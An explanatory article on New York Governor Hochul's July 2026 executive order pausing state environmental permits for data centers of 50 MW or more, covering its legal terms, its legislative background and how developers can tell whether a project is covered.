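# New York's July 2026 statewide moratorium on large data centers

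## What the order did, and what a reader needs to know first

On July 14, 2026, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order No. 62 at a ceremony in Brooklyn. The order immediately stopped the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from processing applications for certain environmental permits to build or expand large data centers, meaning those able to draw 50 megawatts (MW) of electricity or more. Applications that DEC had already found complete could go ahead. The moratorium lasts until the Department of Public Service (DPS) finishes studying how these facilities affect the power grid, the water supply, the air and the communities around them. No other state had imposed a statewide moratorium of this kind. Hochul told the audience that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC11,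 *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

This account of the order's terms relies on analyses published by law firms, not on the order's text. The fullest is Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

### Permits and construction

Much of the news coverage overstated the order's scope. The same Associated Press story opened by saying that "no large data centers can be built" in the state for up to a year, and an earlier version, ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), said the state was blocking "the construction of any new large data centers". CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* described a "one-year pause on building". A client alert from the law firm Anderson Kill, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (2026), makes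 the same mistake in its title, although its body describes the limits correctly.

The order pauses discretionary permits from the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), but it "does not prohibit data center development", as Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* notes. A developer who already holds the necessary DEC permits can keep building. One who needs no discretionary DEC permit can go ahead with local approvals alone, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Towns, cities and counties keep their own powers, so site plan reviews, zoning decisions and building permits continue as before. It is less clear whether projects already under construction can renew their DEC permits. Anderson Kill reads the order as leaving renewals alone, but warns that DEC could read it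 more broadly and advises builders to ask.

Some reporters described the order correctly on the first day. King (2026), in *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, wrote that it "pauses state environmental permits". The governor's staff described it the same way. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* opens by saying that the order delays new construction, but it also quotes a staffer who expected the order to affect only projects that "still need" discretionary DEC permits.

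The permit pause can have much the same effect on a particular developer as the construction ban described in headlines. If a new 200 MW project needs a DEC permit and has no complete application, nobody can lawfully build it while the pause lasts. Many projects will be in that position, since a site of this size may well touch a wetland or need an air permit for its backup generators. It is hard to say how many could proceed without any discretionary DEC permit, but a lender, town board or neighbor who takes "no construction for a year" literally will get some projects wrong. The length of the pause is also uncertain. Hochul's office described it as "up to one year" in the press release that WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* reproduces, whereas Davis Polk tells clients that DEC is holding their applications "for an indefinite period".

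Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* made a different error when it reported that Hochul had signed Senate Bill S10642, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. The Legislature passed the Act on June 4, but Hochul had still not signed it in early December, when *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) described it as making its way to her desk. The order and the Act are easy to confuse because both contain a moratorium and the Act's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, joined Hochul when she signed the order. A developer who looks up the Act to learn the rules now in force will find the wrong threshold, 20 MW, and could lose money as a result.

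### Data centers and the 50 MW line

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computer servers running around the clock. The servers handle tasks such as generating chatbot replies and streaming video. *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026) explains that nearly all the electricity they use ends up as heat, so the operator has to use more power to run fans, pumps and chillers that carry the heat away. Some cooling systems also evaporate large amounts of water. Closed-loop systems avoid much of that but can use considerably more energy. Most sites keep diesel generators for power cuts, which raises concerns about local air pollution, and the generators and cooling equipment can make constant noise.

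Data centers have existed for decades, but AI has made the new ones much bigger. To train a large AI model, a company runs thousands of specialized chips on a single job, often for weeks, and keeps them close together because they constantly exchange results. Each chip draws far more power than an ordinary server processor. Serving the finished model to millions of users takes more of the same hardware. The order is not limited to AI, though. According to Davis Polk's summary, it defines data centers by their equipment, continuous operation and power draw, so a large enough center for cloud storage or video would also qualify. The definition excludes facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

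A megawatt measures the rate at which a site uses electricity. One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts (kW), and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). Utilities bill homes in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and one kWh is the energy a one-kilowatt appliance uses in an hour. Comparing a data center with homes therefore requires converting megawatts into kilowatt-hours. The federal Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* puts the average New York home's use at 571 kWh a month.

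- A 50 MW site running flat out all year: 50,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 438,000,000 kWh
- An average New York home: 571 kWh × 12 months = 6,852 kWh
- Homes per site: 438,000,000 ÷ 6,852 = about 64,000

That is a little under 1 percent of the state's 7.4 million residential electricity customers, for one facility at the bottom of the range the order covers. New Yorkers use less electricity at home than most Americans, so at the national average of 863 kWh a month, the same site would use as much as about 42,000 homes. This is one reason published comparisons differ so much.

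The 64,000 figure assumes that a data center runs at full capacity, because the order counts what a site *can* consume. A real site will usually draw less, and at 80 percent of capacity the figure drops to about 51,000 homes. The comparison also uses yearly averages, while grid planners worry about the hottest afternoons, when a house with its air conditioning on uses several times its average. At that hour, 50 MW would match the demand of far fewer homes, so the annual figure is a poor guide to the strain a site adds at the peak, though it is a fair guide to how much energy the site uses.

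Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* says that data centers of 50 MW and up typically cover at least 150,000 square feet, or about three and a half acres. State officials call these facilities "hyperscale", but the industry generally uses the word for larger ones, usually those above 100 MW, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The order therefore covers some projects that their developers would not call hyperscale. New York already has more than 130 data centers, by Foley & Lardner's count, but so far the largest kind have mostly been built elsewhere.

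### Who decides what

DEC, the state's environmental regulator, decides whether a developer may fill a wetland, run equipment that pollutes the air, take large amounts of water or discharge into a stream. It is the only agency whose permits the order pauses. Hochul also gave it 12 months to report on whether the state's rules on water withdrawals need changing for data centers and other large users.

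The Public Service Commission (PSC) regulates utilities, including what they may charge and the terms on which very large customers get service. The Department of Public Service (DPS) is its staff. DPS investigates, holds conferences and drafts proposals, and the commissioners vote. Any special electricity rate for data centers would be written by DPS and adopted by the PSC. The order gives DPS several jobs related to utility regulation, including a working group on how data centers connect to the grid and a possible fund for grid improvements that data centers would pay for.

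It also gives DPS the environmental study that the length of the pause depends on. DPS is an awkward choice because the study must cover noise, air quality and water as well as energy, and the first three are mostly DEC's subjects. In November, 24 environmental and community groups complained that the first outline dealt mainly with grid connections. Earthjustice's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) reports that the groups wanted the PSC to give DEC and the Department of Health defined roles.

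The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which is not a state agency, runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power market. It also keeps the interconnection queue, the list of projects asking to connect to the grid. Hochul cited that queue as a reason for acting. Data centers had requested nearly 12 GW by May 2026, though developers may never build many of those projects. NYISO issues no environmental permits, and the pause does not remove projects from its queue, so a developer's connection request can move forward there while its application at DEC is frozen.

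Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, does not issue permits for data centers. Hochul told it to publish guidance within 60 days for towns negotiating community benefits with developers. Separately from the order, she said she would ask the Legislature to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centers, which she cannot repeal on her own.

### The legal terms

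The study falls under the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), which requires state and local agencies to consider environmental effects before they make decisions. An older DEC guide, *Environmental Impact Assessment in New York State*, explains that the law covers most projects that agencies propose and every discretionary approval they give to others. The agency must identify significant harms and find ways to reduce them.

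An environmental impact statement usually covers one project on one site. A generic environmental impact statement, or GEIS, covers a whole class of projects. The state's rule, *Generic environmental impact statements* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, allows a GEIS to be "broader, and more general" than a statement about a single site, and sometimes to rest on conceptual information instead of finished plans. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* says agencies will then use the GEIS when they weigh the effects of individual data centers. This lets the state answer common questions once, but data centers differ a great deal. Eric Sjöstedt, a Virginia Tech researcher whom Randolph interviewed, warned against a "blanket solution" because a facility's effects depend heavily on its location, power source and cooling system. The pause ends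 when DPS submits the final GEIS and a findings statement, which sets out the agency's formal conclusions from the study.

The order pauses only discretionary approvals, which an agency may grant, refuse or attach conditions to, using its own judgment. It does not pause ministerial approvals, which an agency must grant to any applicant who meets fixed requirements. Davis Polk gives two examples of what remains available, simple registrations and coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges. In a general permit, DEC has set the conditions in advance for everyone doing a certain kind of work. This probably explains why Davis Wright Tremaine lists only "certain" stormwater permits among those at risk. A developer who qualifies for a general stormwater permit can proceed, while one who needs an individually written permit has to wait.

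The last term, a complete application, has caused the most confusion, partly because of the state's own wording. The governor's press release said that DEC would not issue "any discretionary permits not already deemed complete", but DEC deems applications complete, not permits. Tom's Hardware reported that DEC would issue no more permits to projects "that haven't been completed yet", which wrongly implies that the building itself must be finished.

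In law, a "complete" application is only one that is in the approved form and contains enough for DEC to begin its review, according to the state's *Definitions*, published on the New York State Senate's site. DEC may still ask for more information later or deny the permit. *Time periods for department action on permit applications*, another section of the same law on the Senate's site, gives DEC 15 calendar days from receiving an application to tell the applicant whether it is complete. If something is missing, DEC must say what, and a new 15-day period begins when the applicant submits it. If DEC misses the deadline, the law treats the application as complete. After the application is complete, DEC publishes a notice, invites comments and makes its decision, normally within 90 days if it holds no public hearing.

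The cutoff therefore depends on paperwork and, for some developers, on luck. For example, DEC had until July 16 to rule on the completeness of an application it received on July 1. If it had not ruled when Hochul signed the order on July 14, even a faultless application went on hold.

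## How New York came to impose a moratorium

At the start of 2026, Hochul wanted data centers to keep coming to New York and to pay more for their power. In her State of the State address on January 13, she proposed that large power users that bring few jobs or other benefits should either generate their own electricity or pay extra for grid power, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Tells Data Centers They Must Pay More for Power* (2026). "They have to pay their fair share for the power they use," she said of the companies, according to French's *Hochul targets data centers over cost concerns* (2026). The proposal was consistent with her record of courting technology investment. Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk* lists a 2022 law offering chip makers up to $10 billion in tax credits over 20 years, a $10 billion nanotechnology partnership in Albany, and $90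 million in state money for AI research.

New York Focus' *On Energy and Climate, Hochul Goes Nuclear* (2026) suggested that the idea could win support from both parties, since environmental groups and a growing number of Republicans around the country wanted much the same thing. But Liz Moran of Earthjustice asked whether companies that supplied their own power would have to use clean energy. On the day of the speech, Food & Water Watch's *Gov. Hochul’s Data Center and Nuclear Proposals* (2026) called the governor's plans "dangerous and irresponsible". The national environmental group had called for a nationwide moratorium on new data centers in October 2025, and more than 50 New York groups joined that call in December.

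In February the PSC opened a proceeding to turn the governor's promise into rules for utilities. State lawmakers, including Gonzalez, signaled support, according to *Hochul moves to make data centers pay for grid upgrades* (2026). The proceeding gave the state a process for deciding who pays, and business groups later argued that this made a pause unnecessary.

### The three-year bill

On February 6, two Democrats, Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles, introduced a much tougher measure, S9144. It would have barred state and local governments from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more for at least three years and ninety days, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York State proposes sweeping data center moratorium and regulatory review* (2026). DEC would have used the time to study the industry and write regulations, while the PSC worked out what data centers cost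 other customers and made developers pay it. Krueger argued partly on financial grounds that New York should "avoid getting caught in a bubble that will burst" and keep utility customers from being left with the bill, as quoted in Food & Water Watch's *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026).

S9144 was far broader than anything New York has adopted since, because it would also have frozen local permits, stopping developers who needed only a town's approval.

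More than 100 community, environmental and faith groups sent Hochul and the Legislature a letter on March 2 asking them to pass the moratorium bill. The signers included Citizen Action of New York, the tenants' and immigrants' group Make the Road NY, and Seneca Lake Guardian, which campaigns in the Finger Lakes. Electricity bills were one of their main concerns, and they noted that residential rates had risen 43 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ New York Groups Call for Passage of Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026). That increase explains why the subject was so sensitive, but the figure doesn't show that data centers caused it. The groups claimed only that new data centers could make the trend worse.

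### Maine's veto

In April, before New York imposed its moratorium, Maine's Legislature passed LD 307, which would have frozen permits for data centers larger than 20 MW until November 2027 while a new council studied them. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat who was running for the US Senate, vetoed the bill on April 24.

The Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* quotes her letter to legislators, which said "a moratorium is appropriate". Mills said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned for a closed mill in Jay. The mill had provided about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it shut in 2023. Mills expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The developers also planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which she thought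 avoided the harms that had prompted the bill.

The bill's sponsor, Melanie Sachs, responded that the veto might protect the project in Jay but carried "significant potential consequences for all ratepayers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. Nearly all the Democratic legislators had backed the bill, but they were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Mills said she would set up the study council by executive order anyway, and she signed a separate bill that excluded data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

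New York's lawmakers and governor later handled projects like Jay's with general cutoffs, without naming any site. The Act exempts data centers that have started construction by the day it takes effect, and Hochul's order exempts applications that DEC had already found complete. Jay's developers had several permits and a contract, so they might have qualified under rules like these, depending on what they still needed from the state.

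### The one-year compromise

Supporters of a moratorium rallied at the Capitol in Albany on May 13 (pictured in Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*), and more lawmakers signed on as sponsors. By early June, more than 150 groups and nearly 500 small business owners backed the campaign, according to Food & Water Watch's *Gov. Hochul Must Sign One-Year AI/Crypto Data Center Moratorium Passed by Legislature* (2026).

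The Legislature's leaders did not bring the three-year bill to a vote. Late on June 1, in what was scheduled to be the last week of the session, Gonzalez and Assemblymember Didi Barrett introduced the Responsible Data Center Development Act. Gonzalez explains in the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill* (2026) that the act combined parts of at least six earlier bills. The moratorium came from S9144, and rules on energy costs, water use and the grid came from others. Carl Heastie, the Assembly speaker, called the act a compromise with advocates who had sought a three-year moratorium, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers*.

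The advocates made substantial concessions. The pause shrank to one year and covered only DEC approvals, so towns could keep issuing permits. It also exempted permit renewals and projects already under construction. The 20 MW threshold stayed the same. The bill's text, on the New York State Senate site, ends the freeze after 12 months but gives DEC up to 18 months to finish its environmental report, so permits could have resumed six months before the report was complete. Hochul's order avoids that problem by tying the pause to the study.

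The building trades unions, usually allies of the Democrats, tried to block the bill at the last minute, objecting mainly to the freeze. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, told Inside Climate News that the pause was the only part he opposed, because his members had trained for years to build these facilities. In the Assembly debate, Republicans also warned about lost jobs and accused Democrats of taking control away from local governments. But Senator Rachel May, a Syracuse Democrat, said the projects raised questions for local boards that were "beyond their normal capacity", Newsday reported.

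Both houses passed the Act on June 4, largely along party lines. The Assembly voted 102-39 and the Senate 44-16, according to Newsday and Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* and PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Enacts the responsible data center development act* (2026), report a Senate vote of 43-17.

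On either count, the Act's majorities were just large enough to override a veto, which in New York takes two-thirds of the members of each house, or 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members. Overrides are rare in Albany, and some supporters might not have voted to override a governor of their own party. Still, Hochul could not assume, as Mills could, that a veto would stand.

### Hochul's change of position

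On May 28, a week before the vote, Hochul sounded unlikely to support a statewide moratorium. When reporters asked her about one, she said "This is a local decision for municipalities", because local governments control land use. She called it "not a statewide approach necessarily", but added that she was looking at the issue "intensely" (French, 2026, *New York’s governor doesn’t support statewide data center moratorium*). She declined to take a clear position on the bill, which had not yet passed.

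Hochul's public remarks shifted within days. On June 2, Heastie said the governor's office knew what the Legislature was planning, but he couldn't say whether the office agreed. Hochul's spokeswoman referred reporters to the January plan, Newsday reported. On June 3, at an event in Brooklyn, Hochul said she would look at the one-year moratorium knowing that "the status quo can't continue". Some people still feared a veto, according to The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Six weeks later, she imposed a moratorium herself.

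She attributed the decision to the threat that data centers posed to utility bills and natural resources, and to the uncertainty they created. But those concerns predated July. Large power users were requesting 11.9 GW of connections in February and about 12.7 GW in May, according to TechInformed and Bisnow, so most of the demand already existed when she was still calling siting a local matter.

The politics had changed more. The Legislature had passed a bill that the governor would have to sign, veto or renegotiate by the end of the year, during her re-election campaign. A Siena Research Institute poll of 1,120 registered voters, conducted from June 17 to 23, found that 53 percent of Democrats thought the moratorium would be good for New York. Republicans agreed by 40 percent to 27 and independents by 40 to 24, according to WSHU (2026), even though most Republican legislators had just voted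 against it. WSHU also reported that a majority of all voters approved, which can't be right given those figures. If Democrats made up half the sample, overall support was about 46 or 47 percent, still comfortably ahead of the opposition.

Siena Research Institute's *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Edge Up* (2026) reports that 53 percent of voters named the cost of living as their top issue, while fewer than 10 percent named the environment. Hochul could appeal to those voters by presenting a pause as protection against higher bills. She probably didn't need it to win, since she led her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, by 20 points in the same poll. The timing fits an election-year motive, but it also fits a desire to keep control of a policy that her own party was about to set for her.

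Pressure over individual projects was also growing. On July 13, more than 30 legislators joined environmental and community groups in asking DEC to hold back permits for a data center planned at STAMP, an industrial site in Genesee County. When Hochul signed the order the next day, her office complained of a "patchwork" of local moratoriums, King reported. Her office gave this patchwork as a reason for the state to step in, though in May she had treated local decisions as a reason for it to stay out.

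Hochul preserved some local control. The order leaves zoning and other local approvals alone, and at the signing she said she wanted data centers built only "in places that want them", according to Leib (2026), in *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul announces moratorium on data centers*. She also kept her January position on who should pay, but she was no longer reluctant to have the state stop projects while it worked out the rules.

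### Why she issued an order

Hochul could have imposed a moratorium by signing the Act, but one of her staff told reporters on a press call that the bill was "complicated" and that the order "felt like the fastest way to be able to act now", Axios reported. Her staff also said that the Act raised policy questions that needed more negotiation, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*. Gonzalez, whose bill the governor had bypassed, told Axios that she was "really supportive" and had worked with the governor's office because she agreed that the state had to move quickly. She expected the talks on her bill to cover clearer guidelines for public hearings.

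Speed alone is a weak explanation. The Act's last line makes it take effect immediately, so if Hochul had signed it on July 14, DEC would have had to stop issuing new approvals that day, and for smaller projects too. Foley & Lardner describe the Act as "already on her desk", but legislators had not yet sent it to her, according to a Reuters report cited by Construction Dive. That was probably a small obstacle, because legislative leaders decide when to deliver a bill and could presumably have sent this one if she had asked.

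Besides the one-year pause, the Act contains permanent rules on electricity rates, renewable power and labor, and BTPM (2026) suggests that these may be why the governor's office wanted more time. Hochul could not sign the moratorium without the rules. The Legislature had also finished its session for the year, so any changes would have to wait for a deal with the sponsors. An order was the fastest way to get a pause without the permanent rules, and on that reading her staff's two reasons are much the same.

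Hochul said little about the bill that day. "Well, I'm looking at that", she told ABC News, before mentioning the hundreds of other bills she had to review. Her one stated concern was that a moratorium should not cover data centers serving research, universities and health care. The Act's exemption is narrower than the one in her order: it exempts research facilities controlled by a public research institution, but has no general exception for hospitals or private universities. Few of their data centers would reach 20 MW, so this looks like a weak reason to reject the bill and something the two sides could fix in negotiations.

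The consumer group Public Citizen saw a different motive, saying that Hochul "clearly needed a win" after weakening the state's climate law during budget negotiations. It also accused her of watering down the Legislature's bill. Foley & Lardner report that some lawyers compared the order to her handling of congestion pricing, the toll for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. The Legislature authorized the toll in 2019. Hochul halted it in June 2024, shortly before it was due to start, and later brought it back at a lower price. In both cases she replaced the Legislature's policy with a milder version. But unlike the Act in July, the toll was already law when she halted it, and her data center order started a pause sooner than negotiations over the Act would have.

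The sponsors treated the order as a first step. Kelles, who had wanted three years, called it "a step in the right direction" in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* and asked Hochul to sign the Act next. Based on his exchanges with the governor, Heastie said the order did not mean "that she's looking to veto the bill", according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill.

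## How to tell whether a project is covered

Five questions, asked in this order, settle whether the order stops a project:

1. Does the site house computing equipment that stores, processes or distributes data? If not, the order does not apply.
2. Does the site use 50 MW of electricity or more, or could it? If not, the order does not apply.
3. Does the site mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, or is it part of Empire AI, the research consortium that Hochul launched? If so, it is exempt.
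4. Does the developer need a discretionary permit from DEC? If not, DEC has nothing to hold.
5. Had DEC found the application complete before July 14, 2026? If so, DEC can keep processing it. If not, the application waits until DPS finishes the statewide study.

The permit questions have to be answered separately for each permit, because the order puts individual applications on hold, not whole projects. If a developer has a complete application for an air permit but an incomplete one for a wetland permit, DEC can issue the air permit, but the developer may be unable to build without the wetland permit.

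### What counts as a data center

Carter Ledyard's *New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes most of the definition. A data center is a facility, or a group of facilities on the same or adjoining sites, that houses servers or other computing or telecommunications equipment. The building must have specialized cooling or cybersecurity systems, or backup power that starts without interruption. The equipment must provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery and be able to use 50 MW.

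The building requirement excludes almost nothing, because any one of the three systems is enough and a 50 MW data center would almost certainly have one. The definition also covers a company's private data center, since the services can go to "internal operations" as well as to customers. Davis Polk lists round-the-clock operation as a requirement, but the text that Carter Ledyard quotes says "oftentimes" on a 24-hour cycle, so a center that shuts down when power is expensive would still count.

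It is harder to tell whether the order covers bitcoin mines. They process data all day, but mining is not obviously storage, cloud computing or content delivery. WRVO's *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (2026) reports that the owner of a 107 MW mine in the Finger Lakes announced plans in July to turn it into a data center. DEC would not say whether the order applied, only that it had received no new applications about the change.

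A converted mine would meet the definition. But the order covers only "construction or expansion", and it is unclear whether replacing one kind of computer with another inside an existing building counts as either. This owner has also asked for another 200 MW from the grid, which looks much more like an expansion.

### Measuring the 50 megawatts

The order's wording, "consume or can consume", counts capacity, but Barclay Damon's *Effective Immediately* (2026) describes the threshold as a "peak load" of 50 MW. The two measures usually give the same result, but they would differ for a site with equipment able to draw 60 MW and an expected peak load of 45 MW. The order's wording should prevail, so the developer of such a site should assume that it is covered.

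The evidence needed to prove capacity is less clear. A utility contract might cap a site at 49 MW although the site's wiring could carry more. The developer would argue that the site cannot lawfully use 50 MW, and DEC could reply that the contract could change. None of the law firms' analyses specifies which evidence DEC will accept.

Developers often describe a data center by the power available to its servers, leaving out the chillers and fans. A site with 42 MW of servers and 12 MW of cooling and other equipment totals 54 MW. In the definition as Carter Ledyard quotes it, the 50 MW test grammatically attaches to the computing equipment and its "associated components", and Trinity Consultants' *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* (2026) presents it the same way, so a developer could argue that the cooling doesn't count.

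That argument probably fails. Trinity Consultants themselves describe the pause as covering data centers that can consume 50 MW, and Foley & Lardner also apply the number to the whole data center. A megawatt used by a chiller burdens the grid as much as one used by a server. The quoted definition also doesn't distinguish between grid power and power generated on site, so a developer can't get under the threshold by building a gas plant there.

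### Phases and neighboring buildings

Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) says the order treats facilities on contiguous sites as one data center. Two 30 MW buildings side by side therefore count as one 60 MW data center, even if the developer files for them separately.

At least one developer's lawyer has counted a project's phases together. He told the Rockland County Business Journal that the second phase of DataBank's project, at 15 MW, was below the threshold, and that "even with both phases" the site stayed under 50 MW. The combined total is what counts, because a 15 MW phase could still take a larger site over the threshold.

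Phases that nobody has applied for yet are harder to classify. Suppose a developer seeks permits for a 40 MW building and has told the town that an identical one will follow in five years. The site as proposed to DEC can use only 40 MW, which is a good argument for letting it proceed. But if the developer has already asked the utility for 80 MW, DEC has a good argument that this is the first half of a covered project. The published analyses don't settle the question.

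They also leave open what "contiguous" means when a road or rail line runs between two lots. The quoted definition does not mention ownership, so read literally, it could combine the data centers of two unrelated companies in the same industrial park. The second company to apply would then lose its place because of its neighbor. DEC would probably avoid that result, but a company choosing a site should ask.

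A developer can legitimately avoid the moratorium by actually reducing a project's size. For example, cutting a 60 MW design to 48 MW takes it outside the order's scope. Davis Polk advises clients in early planning to consider such a reduction, but Foley & Lardner warns that the smaller project could be covered later if the Act's 20 MW threshold becomes law.

### The exemptions

The exemptions depend on what a facility is "primarily used" for, so ownership alone should not qualify it. Research includes quantum computing and biomedical work, and the education exemption mentions accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. A hospital group that built a data center mainly to rent space to streaming companies would have a weak claim to the medical exemption.

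No analysis gives a percentage for "primarily" or a way to measure it, such as by floor space, electricity or revenue. If a university's researchers used 60 percent of a center's computing power and commercial tenants provided 80 percent of its revenue, either research or commercial use could be considered primary, depending on the measure.

The research exemption is the easiest to interpret broadly. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* says that the order defines "research" broadly, and Davis Polk suggests that clients check whether an exclusion fits their project. An AI company could argue that training new models is research, as it is in the ordinary sense. But if DEC agreed, some of the largest AI facilities would be exempt from an order written largely because of AI, so DEC would probably resist that reading. A company that hopes to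 rely on the exemption would be safer getting DEC's answer before buying land.

### Which permits matter

Davis Wright Tremaine list wetland, air, water and stormwater approvals among those at risk. For a large data center, the usual ones are:

- air permits for backup diesel generators, or for a power plant on the site
- water withdrawal permits for taking cooling water from a lake, river or well
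- wetland permits, which a project may need for its access road or power line even if the building itself stands on dry ground
- individual permits for discharging wastewater or stormwater

Some projects will need several. Opponents of a proposed data center of at least 300 MW in Lansing, near Ithaca, say the plans include running a power line through wetlands and drawing up to 700,000 gallons of lake water a day in hot weather, according to Rochester Beacon's *Data center opponents see executive order as partial win* (2026).

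A developer can try to avoid needing these permits, for example by building away from wetlands or using a cooling system that needs little water. Hodgson Russ calls the remaining options, simple registrations and existing general permits, a "potentially significant path forward". But backup generators may make these options harder to use for sites above 50 MW. Backing up a site's full load takes many engines, and the more they can emit, the less likely a simple registration is to be enough.

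The order doesn't cover federal or local permits, as Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) notes. A federal permit doesn't replace a missing state permit.

During the pause, town boards still carry out project-specific SEQRA reviews of data centers for their own approvals. The Lansing developer told the Rochester Beacon that its local review was continuing. Beveridge & Diamond write that the pause temporarily bars project-specific SEQRA reviews for data centers, but that can be true only of reviews that depend on a DEC application now on hold.

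### What "complete before July 14" means

Cullen and Dykman's *New York Becomes the First State to Impose a Moratorium* (2026) words the cutoff differently from most of the firms, saying that the hold covers applications that were pending "or" had not been determined complete. On that wording, DEC would have to freeze even a complete application that was still awaiting a final decision. This looks like loose drafting by the firm, since DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), Davis Polk and Foley & Lardner all say that complete applications can proceed.

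An application counts as complete if DEC misses its 15-day deadline, but it is unclear whether the moratorium covers a project whose application became complete this way. If DEC missed the deadline on July 10, the developer could argue that the application was complete four days before the order. DEC could answer that nobody had "determined" it to be complete, which is the word the order uses. The developer's position seems fairer, since the rule exists to stop an agency from gaining by its own delay, but the analyses do not address the question. Carter Ledyard advises owners to confirm their status with DEC in writing, which is especially important for anyone relying on a missed deadline.

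Under the state's permit rules, some applications are also incomplete until the applicant explains whether the project would interfere with the state's limits on greenhouse gas emissions (*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 6 § 621.3*). A developer with a large bank of diesel generators or a gas plant could easily have still been working on that explanation when Hochul signed the order.

### Five invented cases

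The cases below assume that the site is an ordinary commercial data center with no exemption.

A 60 MW data center is large enough to be covered. But if DEC found the developer's only application, for an air permit, complete on June 20, it can continue its review and either grant or refuse the permit. If the developer later enlarges the design to 90 MW and needs a new application, DEC will have to put that application on hold.

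**A 200 MW project has an incomplete application.** DEC received the application in May and asked for more information, which the developer had not supplied by July 14. The application is on hold, and supplying the information in August does not help, because DEC had to find the application complete before the order. The developer can still ask the town for site plan approval but can't lawfully start work that needs the DEC permit.

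A 45 MW data center expanding to 55 MW is probably covered if the expansion needs a discretionary DEC permit. The order applies to expansions and counts buildings on one site together, so the natural reading is to measure how much power the whole site could use when the work is done. The owner could argue that the existing center and the extra 10 MW are each too small to be covered. The existing 45 MW can keep running. An expansion to 49 MW would not be covered.

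The order does not cover a 30 MW project, even if its DEC application is incomplete. The developer should still check for other data centers on adjoining land. If Hochul signed the Act, it would cover a site of this size.

An 80 MW data center that needs no discretionary DEC permit can go ahead with local approvals, even though it is well over the threshold. But if the builders discover halfway through that the access road must cross a protected wetland, they will need a permit that DEC cannot issue during the moratorium.

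### Projects under construction

The order would still cover that 80 MW site even if the developer had already started work. DLA Piper notes that the order, unlike the Act, does not protect projects already under construction. A developer who has poured the foundations but still needs a DEC permit is in the same position as one who has not started building.

The order can therefore treat similar projects differently. For example, one half-built center might have obtained all its permits before breaking ground, while another planned to get its generator permit later, perhaps for sensible scheduling reasons. Only the second would have to wait. Davis Wright Tremaine lists unequal treatment of similar projects among the order's unsettled legal questions.

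Some developers may have vested rights, meaning a legal right to finish under the old rules because they already hold approvals or have invested heavily. In July, the law firm Thompson Hine thought lawsuits over vested rights and other issues were likely, though nobody had sued yet. A developer with permits and a mostly completed building would have a much stronger case than one who had only bought land. Until a court rules, developers would be unwise to assume that money already spent exempts a project.

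Renewals are uncertain for a different reason. Anderson Kill reads the order as leaving them outside the pause. That reading works well for a permit to *operate* existing generators, since renewing it involves neither construction nor expansion. It is weaker for a permit for construction work that expires before the work is finished. The builder must then file a new application, after July 14, for permission to construct a data center, which is close to the kind of application the order pauses.

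The Act exempts renewals, but DLA Piper finds no equivalent exemption in the order, which makes that reading even harder to defend. DEC could infer that Hochul's staff, who had the Act in front of them, left the exemption out on purpose. It could equally decide that halting a half-finished building over an expiring permit serves no environmental purpose.

### Does the order reach further than its text?

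The law firm Anderson Kill tells clients that the order "reaches further than its text first suggests", mainly because it lets DEC require applicants to state in writing whether an application relates to the construction or operation of a data center. DEC can require this statement before it finds the application complete.

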